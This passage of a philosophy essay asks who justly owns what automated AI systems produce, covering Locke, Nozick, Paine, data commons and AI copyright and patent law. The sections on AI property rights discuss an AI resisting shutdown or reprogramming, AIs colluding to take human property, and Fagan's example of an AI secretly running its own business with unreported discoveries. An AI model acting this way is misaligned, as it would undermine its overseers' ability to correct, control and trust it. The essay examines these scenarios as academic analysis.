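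The law treats land somewhat similarly. Under the doctrine of adverse possession, which Claeys discusses at length, a squatter who occupies someone's land openly, exclusively and without permission for a period set by statute can become its owner. The old owner loses title for failing to act in time, regardless of when somebody first cleared the land. Claeys defends a version of Locke's theory that judges property rules by how well they help people put things to productive use, and an heir who shut the plant and forgot about it would do badly by that standard. But it is easy to keep control of a plant that repairs itself. The heir only has to keep the deed, without the daily work that the rancher's family did to feed their horses.

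Locke's acorn example suggests that title doesn't fade at all. Gathering the acorns made them the man's property, and boiling them didn't make them any more his. If ownership begins with some event and lasts until the owner gives it up, the founder's labor only had to establish ownership of the first system, not produce the medicine. The founder then owned the second system because the first one made it from the founder's materials, and the same reasoning applies to each later system, through the tenth successor, and to the medicine. If the founder was free to give all this away, the heir's title is as good as the founder's was.

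This is closer to how people think about ownership, and it answers the objection about fading. But it gives labor only a very small part in justifying ownership. The founder's title extends from the first system to the medicine through the rule that whoever owns the tools and materials owns the product, and that rule would apply equally if the founder had won the first system in a lottery. In Locke's day, the owner of a plow had to guide it or pay someone who did, so it hardly mattered whether the harvest was theirs because of the plow or because of the plowing. It matters at the medicine plant, where the machines run without anyone's labor. A critic can accept that the founder earned the first system, which may have been worth a great deal, and still doubt that a few years of programming earned every better system that would ever come from it.

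The heir's title also depends on how somebody, before the founder arrived, first took the land, metal and fuel from the common stock. That taking had to satisfy Locke's proviso, however many free transfers came later.

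## Do AI owners leave enough and as good for others?

Locke thought people could acquire property through labor, but only as much as they would use before it spoiled. They also had to leave enough and as good for others and help anyone in desperate need. A landowner in 1689 could claim to meet these conditions without giving up much, since there was paid work in England and land in America that Locke considered vacant. Owners of AI capital may find them harder to meet, because people whose labor nobody wants to buy can't do much with what the owners leave.

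### Spoilage, sufficiency and charity

Locke's rule against spoilage forbids waste but allows holdings of any size. A man who gathers a hundred bushels of apples owns all of them, but if they rot in his barn, he has taken his neighbors' share. If the crop in a fenced field perishes unpicked, anyone else may take over the field. Money doesn't rot, so people can easily save it without breaking the rule, and Locke argued that they tacitly consented to unequal holdings when they agreed to use it. Company shares don't rot either, so the heir to the medicine plant can accumulate them without limit. The heir would break the rule only by doing something like letting doses expire in a warehouse to keep the price high.

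Locke explains the condition that takers leave enough and as good by comparing land to a river. A man who takes a long drink harms nobody, because the rest of the river is still there. Locke adds that a farmer who encloses land increases the common stock, since ten cultivated acres yield at least as much food as a hundred wild ones. Both points support the farmer while there is spare land. Once it is gone, he can still say that there is more food, but people without land have to pay for it. An AI owner who points to cheap and plentiful goods is in the same position as the farmer after the spare land is gone.

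Locke wrote that labor gives title "at least where there is enough, and as good". Widerquist reports in *The Problem of Property* that some scholars read this as a description of a time of plenty, which leaves open what happens afterwards, rather than as a condition. Widerquist doubts this reading because Locke keeps insisting that the taker does no "injury" or "prejudice" to others, which sounds like a justification. Some libertarians would drop the condition anyway, because they think nobody has a right to unowned resources. But anyone can walk across a field before it is fenced, and fencing it gives everyone else a duty to stay out that they never agreed to, so the owner surely needs to justify it to them.

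Locke sets out the duty of charity in his *First Treatise*, in a passage that Pomona College's *Rights of necessity* (2012) prints beside similar ones from Bonaventure and Aquinas. Locke says that someone in extreme want who has no other way to live has a title to what others can spare. Owners may not use that person's need to make him a "vassal", any more than a strong man may enslave a weak one by holding a dagger to his throat. Aquinas thought that a person in urgent danger could take the goods, secretly or openly, without committing theft. Scholars disagree about whether Locke gave the needy a right or only gave the rich a duty.

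Widerquist suggests that Locke may have assumed the market provides enough jobs for people who are able to work. Charity would then be for the few who aren't. Under full automation, nobody could live by working, so everyone without property would qualify. A patient who will die without the medicine and can't pay for it has a strong claim to a dose, and the heir couldn't demand obedience in return. But the duty of charity covers only extreme want, so an heir who gave everyone food and medicine could keep the rest.

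### When labor stops limiting what people take

Locke counted on the limits of human labor to keep holdings modest. If a family can work 20 acres, then 20 acres is roughly what it gets. Long before AI, landowners could farm more than this by hiring workers, but they had to pay wages, so part of the harvest went to people without land. Someone with 10,000 driverless machines that work 20 acres each can farm 200,000 acres without paying wages.

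Automation also lowers the value of what remains for others. Locke said that early owners did no harm because the same plenty was left "to those who would use the same Industry". Everyone could work with their hands, so anyone left good land could make a living from it. A seam of ore or a stretch of desert is worth much less to someone with no machines, who would have to compete with machine-made goods. An AI owner could therefore leave half the world's land untouched and still leave most people with nothing they could live on.

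Space looks like the easiest place to leave enough for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks what a private astronaut who clears a place on Mars comes to own: the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The plot is the sensible answer for a human astronaut, but robots might clear the whole planet, and the labor rule would then seem to give all of it to their owner. There would still be other planets and a great many asteroids, so taking one asteroid is a little like drinking from a river. But the ones that are cheapest to reach would go to whoever sent machines first, and the rest wouldn't be as good.

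If resources do run out, even the earliest owners may have broken Locke's condition. In the argument as Nozick describes it, Z is the first person for whom there isn't enough left to take. Y, who took the last good piece, made Z worse off and so broke the condition. But X, who came just before, left Y unable to take anything legitimately, so X broke it too, and so on back to the first person who took anything. Nozick responds by distinguishing the loss of the chance to become an owner from the loss of free use of things one could use before. If only the loss of use counts, Y has done Z no wrong as long as Z can still use what remains.

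### Worse off than what?

Nozick then raises the harder question of what baseline to compare people's situation with. Suppose a worker earned 40 a year before automation and earns 10 after it. With a baseline of *B*, the owners owe the worker *B* − 10, or nothing if *B* is below 10.

- Life without private property might be worth 5 to the worker. The owners owe nothing.
- The worker's earlier income was 40. Measured against that, the owners owe 30.
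- An equal share of what the common stock could yield might be 60. The owners owe 50.

Whether someone concludes that AI owners have left enough for others depends mostly on the baseline they choose, because the facts about automation are the same in each case.

Nozick used something like the baseline of 5. He thought a society with private property produces so much more than one without it that almost nobody falls below this level, except in a catastrophe. He also didn't count losses from competition. If I take some unowned materials, make what you sell, and drive down your price, I haven't worsened your position in the way that matters to him. The worker's fall from 40 to 10 is this kind of loss.

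Nozick's view can still require payment under full automation. If the worker's income falls to 0 and all the land has owners, the worker can't go back to living off the land and is 5 worse off than without private property. Nozick thought private property benefits people who own nothing partly by letting unpopular people look for work with many different employers, but this doesn't help when nobody is hiring. Still, the 5 a worker would have without private property is a very low standard. Widerquist complains that comparing living standards this way lets people say that a starving person with a cell phone is doing fine, since nobody could buy a cell phone in the state of nature. The comparison also ignores the independence people lose when they can no longer support themselves without somebody's permission.

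Ownership of the medicine plant is easier to justify under Nozick's theory than ownership of land. He imagines a researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. The researcher takes nothing that others would otherwise have had, and neither does someone who buys up the whole supply. The heir could make the same argument. But Nozick adds that if other people would eventually have found a substance anyway, its discoverer's rights might weaken with time, and "its bequest might be limited". For the same reason, he suggests that a patent should last about as long as independent discovery would have taken. If a rival AI system would have invented the medicine six months later, the founder's patent should last six months, and the heir might have nothing left of it to inherit. Nozick would also object if the heir bought up all the land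 or water that other people needed, even through voluntary trades.

The baseline of 40 stretches a principle from Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96. Paine held that nobody born after civilization began should be worse off than if they had been born before it. He was comparing the European poor with Native Americans, who he thought lived better. His comparison did not involve workers who had lost their jobs to machines, but his reasons partly carry over. Hunters need ten times as much land per person as farmers, so a populous country can't return to hunting, and Paine concluded that it should compensate the people whom farming had made worse off. A country that depends on machines may be just as unable to return to its old jobs.

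But it isn't obvious that anyone has a right to their old income. If payments replaced lost wages, a surgeon whose income fell from 400 to 10 would get 390, while someone who was never able to work would get nothing. Children born after automation have no earlier income to compare with. Paine's own plan avoids these results by paying everyone, rich or poor, £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. A payment based on what an ordinary person could have earned before automation would fit his principle better than one based on each worker's lost wages.

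Paine justified the payments by arguing that farmers own the improvements they make but not the earth itself, so they owe the community a "ground-rent". He wanted to collect it when property passed to an heir, and he set the community's share at a tenth. If the medicine plant is worth 1,000 units, its heir would pay 100, or one year's output, and somewhat more if the founder was a distant relative. Paine called the payments "a right, and not a charity", but he also defended the owner's right to the rest.

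Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner believe that people own themselves but have equal claims to natural resources. In *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, Steiner (2009) argues that when everything has an owner, leaving enough and as good for others means giving each person an equal share of the value of those resources. Owners would pay that value into a global fund. He argues that free exchange can't cancel this debt, because every product is made from natural materials, and the validity of a title to the product depends on the validity of the titles to those materials.

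The sum of 50 slightly misstates Steiner's view because it subtracts the worker's 10 from the 60. Steiner's payment is unconditional, so the worker would get all 60 and keep the 10. The 60 also counts only what nature provides, which for Steiner includes genetic information but not software, factories or the human labor that went into them. If an automated economy produces 200 per person, the worker's share is 60 when land, energy and minerals account for 60 of that, but only 8 when they account for 8. As machines improve, this share could rise or fall.

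Nozick reasonably asks those who believe in a common stock how it came to belong to everyone. A group that claims to own the minerals under its territory needs a theory of ownership just as much as a person who stakes out a mine. Steiner answers that keeping more than an equal share forcibly excludes others from resources they would have been equally free to use. Steiner's view seems a better starting point than the baseline of 5, which leaves all the gains from taking resources to the people who happened to take them. But equal freedom to use the earth isn't obviously the same as owning an equal share of its market value.

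### Is the writing behind AI a commons?

Besides using raw materials, AI systems like the one in the medicine plant learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and their owners may owe something for that. In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political theorist Markus Furendal (2024) thinks licenses could cover some of what they may owe. In 2022, image generators often imitated Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist who had posted high-quality fantasy pictures online with detailed descriptions. A developer could pay an artist like him to use the pictures, as Adobe has paid people for short videos of themselves walking or opening doors.

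Licenses work much less well for everybody else, partly because one person's texts and records are worth almost nothing until a developer combines them with those of many other people. Some companies help individuals sell their data, but most users can earn only $5 to $15 a month. If the heir set aside 20 of the plant's 100 units for ten million writers, each would get 0.000002 units a year. A defender of the labor justification could call this fair pay for a small contribution, but Furendal expects the writers would find it disappointing.

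Consent is a bigger problem, because many of the contracts were made before anyone foresaw AI training. Programmers have answered each other's questions on the forum Stack Overflow since 2008. When the company sold AI developers access to those answers and users complained, it pointed to a clause in its terms that made their posts its property. Many users had accepted those terms before they had heard of training data, so they could hardly have meaningfully agreed to this use.

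Furendal therefore prefers to treat the data as a digital commons, which AI companies are enclosing as landlords once enclosed pastures. People would have a claim to compensation as members of the public, not as authors, so someone who never posted anything would get as much as the forum's best programmer. This avoids the problem of tiny payments but gives up the idea that the writers earn the money through their labor.

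A data rent would apply Paine's ground rent to this commons. Developers would pay a fixed charge for each gigabyte they use in training, and the money would fund a basic income. It is fairly clear when to collect the rent, since training is a distinct stage, and nobody would have to work out what each sentence contributed. The rate would be rather arbitrary, though, as Paine's tenth was. A gigabyte of medical research would also cost the same as a gigabyte of spam, and developers might pay nothing for human writing if their system learned only from text written by other machines, as the tenth successor of the founder's system could. Furendal's possible answer is that if the original data belonged to everyone, the data that machines generate from it arguably does too.

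The most direct reply is that reading a text takes nothing from its author. Fencing a pasture keeps other shepherds out, but copying a forum leaves it there for rivals to copy too. In Furendal's version of this objection, AI companies are like power plants on a stream that own the electricity they generate but leave the water flowing for others. He answers that the first companies still gain an advantage that nobody will have again. They collected human writing when it was plentiful and cheap, and machine-made text may now crowd it out and put the journalists who write good articles out of work. He also expected AI systems to get worse if they learned from each other's output, but they have kept improving since 2024, so this part of his answer looks weaker now.

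The reply is correct about the text itself. A translator still has her translations after an AI system learns from them. She loses customers, but Nozick wouldn't count that loss. Harmless use can still require permission, though. If a stranger sleeps in my spare room while I'm away and leaves it spotless, I have lost nothing but can still object, because the room is mine. So it matters whether online writing is jointly owned or unowned. If it is unowned, like Locke's river, developers may use it without permission. Locke treated the common land of an English parish differently, because the parishioners owned it jointly and nobody could enclose any of it without their consent. Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that AI wealth was taken from the public makes sense only if online writing is more like the parish land.

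### Inherited knowledge

A broader version of the argument doesn't depend on training data. In *ubi and flat tax*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon compared average incomes in rich and poor countries and concluded that at least 90% of income in rich societies comes from social capital, which their members own jointly. If people in one country earn 50 on average and equally hardworking people in another earn 5, the other 45 seems to come from living in the richer country. Simon thought one could argue on moral grounds for a flat income tax of 90% to return this wealth to its owners.

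Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly (2008) point out in *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance* that output per person in the United States has grown more than twentyfold since 1800, although people are presumably no cleverer and work no harder. Robert Solow calculated that technical change accounted for nearly 90% of productivity growth from 1909 to 1949, and William Baumol attributed nearly 90% of current output to innovation since 1870. An engineer today produces far more than an equally educated engineer a century ago because other people have since solved many design problems. Alperovitz and Daly call this knowledge an unearned gift from the past and ask why its benefits go so heavily to the rich. According to Dollars & Sense's *Unjust Deserts by Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly*, they combine this argument with older views that economic rent should go to society as a whole because outside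 forces create it.

These percentages don't divide credit as neatly as they seem to. Solow's figure covers only productivity growth, not all income, and it counts any growth that labor and capital can't explain as technical change. Simon's comparison shows that a worker would earn little without a rich society, but that society also needs its workers to produce much. Elaine Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, objects that even if innovation depends mostly on accumulated knowledge, it doesn't follow that everyone deserves an equal share of the resulting wealth. That seems right about desert, because nobody alive today invented calculus or the steam engine. If the heir has done nothing to deserve the inheritance, the patients haven't either.

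A defender can argue, without appealing to desert, that a gift should by default be shared equally when nobody has a special claim to it. Furendal explains that the philosopher Philippe van Parijs argues along these lines and regards the taxes that fund a basic income as fees producers pay for using what everyone has received. It is less clear who counts as everyone. Simon's joint owners are the members of a particular society, but AI systems learn from writing from many countries, and much of the science behind a new medicine comes from abroad. A fund for the citizens of one rich country would leave out many people with an equally good claim.

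The argument from inherited knowledge applies more strongly to the medicine plant than to an engineer's salary, because the engineer adds some work to what earlier people discovered and the heir adds none. But people can also benefit from inherited knowledge through low prices. If anyone can use the same knowledge to build a rival plant, competition will push the price of the medicine down toward its cost, and patients will get most of the benefit without a tax. The heir can keep the benefit only if something, such as a patent or a shortage of chips, keeps rivals out.

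Even then, as Furendal notes, the commons argument shows why AI companies should share their gains but not why they should lose ownership, since a capital grant or basic income might be enough.

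## Could the machine own its product, or no one?

The heir, the founder, the writers and the public may all have some claim to the medicine plant's income, but the AI system does all the work there. If labor gives title, perhaps the system should own what it makes. But if a machine can't own anything, a strict follower of Locke might conclude that nobody owns the product.

### The machine as a laborer

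In Locke's argument, people own their labor only because they own themselves. The horse in section 28 does not own itself, and an AI system would have a stronger claim than the horse to what it produces only if it were a person.

Locke didn't think a person had to be human. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he defined a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection, which can consider itself as the same thing at different times and places. He added that the word applies only to intelligent agents "capable of a law, and happiness, and misery". Current AI systems reason well, but nobody knows whether anything can go well or badly for them. It is also hard to say what would count as the person, since the plant may run a thousand copies of one model, each starting afresh with every batch. If each copy were a person, one that lasted an hour could make little use of property.

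If the system is a person anyway, the heir can't own it, even if it agreed to be owned, because Locke held that nobody can sell themselves into slavery. The founder might answer that makers own what they make. In the *First Treatise*, Locke considered a similar argument, that fathers have absolute power over their children because they gave them life, and replied that parents don't design their children's bodies. The founder designed more of the system than any parent designs of a child, but AI systems acquire most of their abilities in training, and their developers understand only part of what goes on inside them.

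Even if the system were a person, it wouldn't own the doses, because it makes them from chemicals that already belonged to the heir. A closer comparison is a kidnapper who locks a carpenter in a workshop and forces her to build chairs from his wood. The wood was his, but he owes her for the work and for locking her up. If supplies and the use of the building account for 30 of the plant's 100 units, the system could claim up to 70 for every year it has run. It would have a stronger claim to the formula than to the doses, because the heir supplied no materials for the formula.

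The comparison with forced labor is weaker if the founder built the system to enjoy its work. Such a system might turn down wages and time off. Drugging a worker into cheerfulness overrides what the worker wanted before, but this system never wanted anything else. The founder profits from this design, which is a good reason to distrust the system's consent, but it doesn't show that the system has lost anything.

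Whether the system could deserve an income also depends on whether anything is good or bad for it. It invented a useful medicine, which is an excellent basis for deserving something. But a painting can deserve admiration and still have no use for money. If nothing is good or bad for the system, paying it 70 units benefits only whoever controls its account. If it does have interests, a critic can still object that its diligence came from training, but the same objection applies to people, since much of their diligence comes from upbringing.

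### The case against legal personhood

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Companies are legal persons even though shareholders own them, so a legislature could let the system hold a bank account without deciding whether it owns itself.

A company, however, has people behind it. In Delaware, for example, every director of a corporation must be a human being, as the law professor Frank Fagan points out in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026). Fagan also considers the suggestion that an AI with legal personhood could pay its own taxes and damages. He answers that it could escape both as a human owner could, by creating untraceable AIs to do the work and secretly collecting their earnings. People could exploit AI personhood too. If the heir transferred the riskiest production to an AI person with 5 units in its account, a patient poisoned by the medicine could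 recover only 5 units from it.

People already hide money in shell companies, and governments respond by tracing the owners rather than abolishing companies. But software can copy itself far more easily than a lawyer can register companies, so Fagan's worry seems serious. It removes much of the practical benefit of making AIs legal persons, and the risk to patients is a reason against doing so now. Still, neither point shows that a machine could never have a moral claim to its work.

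### Property rights to keep the peace

The best-known proposals for AI property rights don't depend on whether machines have earned anything. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would let advanced AIs make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them. Their proposal covers AIs that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks and have goals of their own, whether or not they are conscious.

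Under current law, a company may shut down or reprogram its AI whenever it likes. It has good reason to do so if the AI's goals overlap 40% with its own and a replacement's would overlap 80%. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. In an invented example, mutual peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack 1, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim 0.

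Trade changes these payoffs. If years of exchange add 10 to what each side gets from peace, mutual peace is worth 13, and neither side would give that up to gain 4. An attack is still the best response to an attacker, so in this example trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The trades have to be small, because no court could enforce a single contract in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other. After a breach, there would be nobody left to sue. But people could give an AI computing time in return for a cure for a cancer, and both sides would gain. The AI needs property rights to keep what it receives. Once it owns something, the threat of a fine can also deter it. Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be shut down would work less well on its own, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. They don't think AIs need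 political rights such as the vote.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues that AIs could have a reason to respect human property even if they wanted nothing from human workers. Assadi compares their position to that of the other 49 US states, which could change the Constitution to seize the roughly $1 trillion of wealth in Alaska and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because every other owner would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. AIs with savings would have the same reason to leave human property alone. Assadi would give AIs the right to earn wages, refuse tasks, and own things like land and shares, but only once they have lasting goals, which Assadi thought current models lacked.

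Assadi also compares AIs without rights to slaves, to make the point that slaves revolt. If AIs had rights, companies would have a further reason to make them safe, because they could recover the cost of training only from AIs that chose to pay it back.

Both arguments would give rights to AIs for reasons that have little to do with work. Salib and Goldstein's argument would give nothing to a perfectly obedient system that invented the medicine, because such a system threatens nobody, but it might give rights to a dangerous system that had never done anything useful. Assadi's plan would also protect the heir's property, however little the heir had done for it. People could own anything except AIs, so the heir would lose the system but keep the building, the land and any shares.

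Salib and Goldstein answer the objection that human labor may become worthless by arguing that people can find work even if AIs are better at everything. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour from research and would need an hour to inspect a building. It gains by paying a person $50 to do the inspection. But this works only while AI time is scarce. If the AI can run another copy of itself for $2 an hour, nobody will pay a person more than $2 for the job. Under full automation, people would have to trade with what they own, which is the situation Assadi has in mind.

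Daniel Filan raised the main objection to Assadi in an interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. AIs could agree to protect the property of everyone who produces something and take it from everyone who doesn't. People would lose everything, and a productive AI would have no reason to think it was next. Assadi replied that today's best AI will also be obsolete one day, and wouldn't want to live under a rule that those who don't work don't eat. He added that if upgrades could save AIs from obsolescence, perhaps people could be upgraded too, but Filan thought AIs would probably be much easier to upgrade. Assadi's first reply is better, but it works only if AIs care about what they own after they stop being useful.

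The argument also fails if one AI becomes powerful enough to need no partners, or if AIs coordinate so well that they can rob people without frightening each other. Assadi puts the chance of runaway self-improvement through software alone at 5–10%. METR later found that AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, which is some reason to think the chance is higher, but doesn't show that progress could run away without more chips. Even a peaceful AI could eventually buy nearly everything worth owning if it saved most of its wages. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that rights would empower AIs, but expect the incentives for peace to outweigh it.

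### Works without an author

US copyright law comes close to the other answer, that nobody owns what a machine makes. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by his Creativity Machine, a system he had built. He listed the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture, and Thaler went to court.

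The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled against Thaler on March 18, 2025. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Millett (2025) wrote for the court that the Copyright Act of 1976 doesn't define "author", but its rules make sense only if authors are human. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a surviving spouse and children. Authors also own their copyright as soon as they create a work, which suggests that something unable to own property can't be an author.

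Millett added that this last point hasn't always held. In the nineteenth century, copyright protected books written by married women in the United States, but the law barred the women from owning the copyrights. So someone can do creative work and be unable to own it. If the medicine plant's system were a person, it would be in a similar position.

Thaler also argued that the machine was his employee, since the law treats an employer as the author of what its staff create. The court answered that a human still has to create the work first. Finally, he argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. This is close to the founder's claim, but the court didn't decide it because Thaler had given up the argument earlier in the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on March 2, 2026 (Schneider, 2026, *The Final Word?*), which leaves the ruling in place without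 endorsing it.

People who work with AI can still be authors, but it is unclear how much they must contribute. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. According to Mondaq, he argues that using AI is no different from using a camera. The Copyright Office refused to register the image, and Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reported in July that Allen was asking a federal court to overturn the decision.

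The human authorship rule fits Locke's view that a work no person labored on has no first owner. But US copyright law exists mainly to benefit the public, not to reward labor. Millett cited earlier rulings that the author's reward is secondary, and in 1991 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that hard work alone earns a copyright. Someone who spends a year copying names into an ordinary phone book doesn't own the facts in it.

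Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, applies the labor argument to AI output and asks whether the labor that counts is the user's, the engineers', or that of the people whose work trained the model. Elmahjub compares the user to a client who commissions a painting and describes what to paint, but doesn't paint it. On this view, users should own only what they add themselves, such as their edits, and the rest should be free for everyone. Elmahjub argues this partly on the grounds that users can't predict what the model will produce. That seems too strict a test of authorship, since a photographer waiting at a waterhole can't predict what the leopard will do either.

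Other countries have different rules. British law gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it, who could well be the heir. In 2023, a Beijing court recognized copyright in an AI image because the user had refined it at length. In March 2025, another Chinese court rejected a claim from a designer who couldn't reproduce her own Midjourney images or document her creative choices.

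### Inventions without an inventor

The formula for the medicine is an invention, so patents matter more to the heir than copyright. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) keeps the rule that only human beings can be inventors. An inventor must have conceived the invention, which means having formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A general goal or research plan isn't enough, so the founder's hope of building something that would find useful drugs doesn't make the founder the inventor of this one. No one can validly patent the medicine if no human conceived it.

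The test depends on who had the idea, not on how hard anyone worked, so it follows the labor argument only loosely. It may also be easier to pass than it sounds. The USPTO treats AI as a tool like laboratory equipment, even when it generates ideas, and generally presumes that the people named in an application are the real inventors. It is hard to say what should happen when a chemist reads the machine's formula, understands every detail and applies for a patent, because the chemist has a complete idea of the invention but got it from the machine.

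Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the new guidance replaced a February 2024 version even though the underlying law had not changed. In their view, the office is telling examiners to apply the same court decisions more flexibly and grant patents more readily. The rule that inventors must be human may therefore block few applications as long as some person takes part.

### What the owner keeps anyway

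Even if nobody owns the formula, the heir still owns the vials. They are ordinary goods, made from the heir's chemicals, and patients have to pay for them. The heir can also keep the formula secret by making staff and suppliers sign confidentiality agreements and requiring buyers to agree not to analyze the medicine. Other people then can't use the formula, even if it belongs to everyone.

How long secrecy lasts depends on the product. A rival chemist can buy a vial and may not be bound by the contracts the heir's customers signed. Suppose the rival needs two years to work out the formula, and competition then cuts the plant's income from 100 units a year to 20. The heir would collect 200 units before the price fell. A company that sells answers from a model on its own servers never has to hand over the model, so its secret could last much longer. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter*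 welcomed the human authorship rule but expected it to have little practical effect. That is probably right for most large AI companies, because they can rely on secrecy, contracts and control of their machines.

### Fagan's case for a traceable owner

Fagan thinks the law should avoid ownerless AI. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that when an AI creates another AI without instructions, nobody owns the new one. Fagan replies that an untaxed program with no known owner could undercut competitors who pay tax, and that people might cut their links to AIs to get this advantage.

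Fagan imagines a company, Parent, Inc., whose AI looks for gaps between existing patents. Told to make a profit, the AI secretly sets up its own business and sells medical software based on discoveries it never reported. It keeps the software's workings secret because it can't hold a patent. Fagan would give the business to Parent under the old doctrine of accession, which assigns a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to, as when the owner of a cow gets its calf. The same rule would cover a program that appears a hundred years and many generations later, as long as someone can trace it to the company, so the founder's successors would own a medicine invented by the tenth AI system in the line.

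When nobody can trace an AI, Fagan would usually let the first person to gain control of it keep it, like a hunter who catches a wild animal. An AI found on a firm's private server should normally belong to the firm. One that is loose on rented cloud servers should go to whoever first gets decrypted access to it, since the cloud company has done nothing to improve it. If an AI is harmful or not worth catching, the government could offer a bounty.

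Fagan says that Parent contributed more than its AI, because the AI wouldn't exist without it. But Fagan argues for accession on grounds of efficiency, because companies will invest less in AI if they can't keep what it produces. Fagan even rejects splitting the proceeds, because a split only divides the wealth while investment can increase it. That conclusion is hasty, because Fagan also allows that less than full investment may be enough for the company to build the AI. If the founder would have built the system for 70 of the 100 units, assigning the other 30 to someone else doesn't prevent any inventions.

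The case for having a traceable owner is that somebody should pay the taxes and compensate people the machine harms, though it doesn't have to be the heir. This case is stronger than the one for giving the owner everything the machine produces.

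## Can anyone deserve what a machine made?

An heir who can't claim the medicine through labor might still deserve the income from it. The standard for desert is easier to meet than Locke's, since it doesn't matter whether the chemicals once belonged to everybody or whose labor went into them. Something about the heir only has to make 100 units a year a fitting reward.

### Cost, effort and contribution

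But whatever makes the heir deserving must be a fact about the heir. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this "aboutness principle" to the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Thomas Mulligan, a philosopher who thinks justice consists in giving people what they deserve, gives the example in *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?* (2018) that Lane can't deserve a scholarship on the basis of her sister's transcript. For the same reason, the heir can't deserve the plant's income on the basis of the founder's programming. Many philosophers add that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. That is more doubtful, since diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food seem to deserve compensation even though they aren't responsible for their illness.

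Philosophers who think people can deserve an income have mostly based it on cost, effort or contribution. Mulligan (2018), in *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, rejects cost because a racist who suffers from having to work alongside Black colleagues doesn't deserve higher pay for it. Effort is a slightly better basis, since hard work usually produces something. But a gardener who spends the summer weeding an unplanted plot doesn't deserve a larger share of the vegetables. People also work hard now so that the same job will be easier later, and paying for effort alone would penalize them for having learned.

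That leaves contribution, though Mulligan thinks it counts only if it comes from merit. Suppose a foolish chief executive spends all the firm's cash on oil on a whim, and an earthquake then raises oil prices sharply. The firm prospers while a careful rival fails. The foolish executive has contributed more than the rival but hardly deserves more.

Kershnar (2005, *Giving Capitalists Their Due*) extends the contribution view to owners, arguing that they generally deserve their profits and losses for what they add to other people's welfare. To show that contribution matters more than effort, Kershnar compares a worker who digs for 10 hours with a backhoe and one who digs for 50 hours with a shovel. The backhoe driver gets ten times as much done and, in Kershnar's view, may well deserve considerably more pay. This is convincing when a worker drives the backhoe. But most of the extra digging comes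 from the machine, and if the workers swapped tools, they would presumably swap wages too. If the backhoe drove itself, its owner would not need to be there, and it would be much less clear what the owner had contributed.

### Marginal product and unearned talent

Economists can measure contribution by marginal product. John Bates Clark wrote in 1899 that under free competition workers tend to receive "what labor creates" and capitalists "what capital creates" (quoted in the Mises Institute's *Economic Indulgences*). The economist Frank Knight objected that this is only a tendency, and that society doesn't consist entirely of producers. Children and people too ill to work have a marginal product of zero, but few would conclude that they should get nothing.

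The present-day economist Gregory Mankiw holds a view similar to Clark's. In a passage Mulligan quotes, Mankiw observes that people rarely mind the fortunes of Steven Spielberg or J. K. Rowling but resent the banker whose firm survived on a government bailout. Mulligan also judges pay by contribution, but he rejects Mankiw's view that high American salaries mostly reflect it.

Marginal products are hard to separate when people produce things together. Mulligan uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which the group could form. Suppose a capitalist has tools and there are two workers. With the tools, one worker produces $10 and both together produce $17. The workers produce nothing without the tools, and the tools produce nothing without a worker. A capitalist who joins last adds $17, one who joins between the two workers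 adds $10, and one who joins first adds nothing. Each of these happens in two of the six possible orders, so the capitalist's average is $9. Each worker's average is $4.

John Rawls raised a deeper objection, which applies to the workers as much as to the capitalist. "We do not deserve our place in the distribution of native endowments," he wrote, and he thought even the character that enables people to work hard depends largely on a fortunate upbringing. The mathematician Terence Tao won the Fields Medal for brilliant work, but at seven he was already better at mathematics than most adults. If he didn't deserve that ability, it may seem that he can't deserve the medal.

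This argument proves too much, since it implies that nobody could ever deserve anything. Alan Zaitchik replied that any argument with that implication must be flawed, because a person who bakes an apple pie surely deserves a slice. Kershnar adds that nobody can deserve the ability to make an effort, or a planet with air on it, without having caused their own existence. George Sher denies that people need to deserve whatever makes them deserving, as long as things like the capacity for effort aren't distributed too unequally. Wu (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Desert*, makes the related point that exerting effort counts, not having the ability to exert it.

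The replies to Rawls do not show that the heir deserves an income from the plant. They apply to people who do something with their luck. A pianist can deserve applause although luck gave her good hands, because she still has to play. The heir was lucky too, but the plant runs without the heir's work.

### A productive machine and an idle owner

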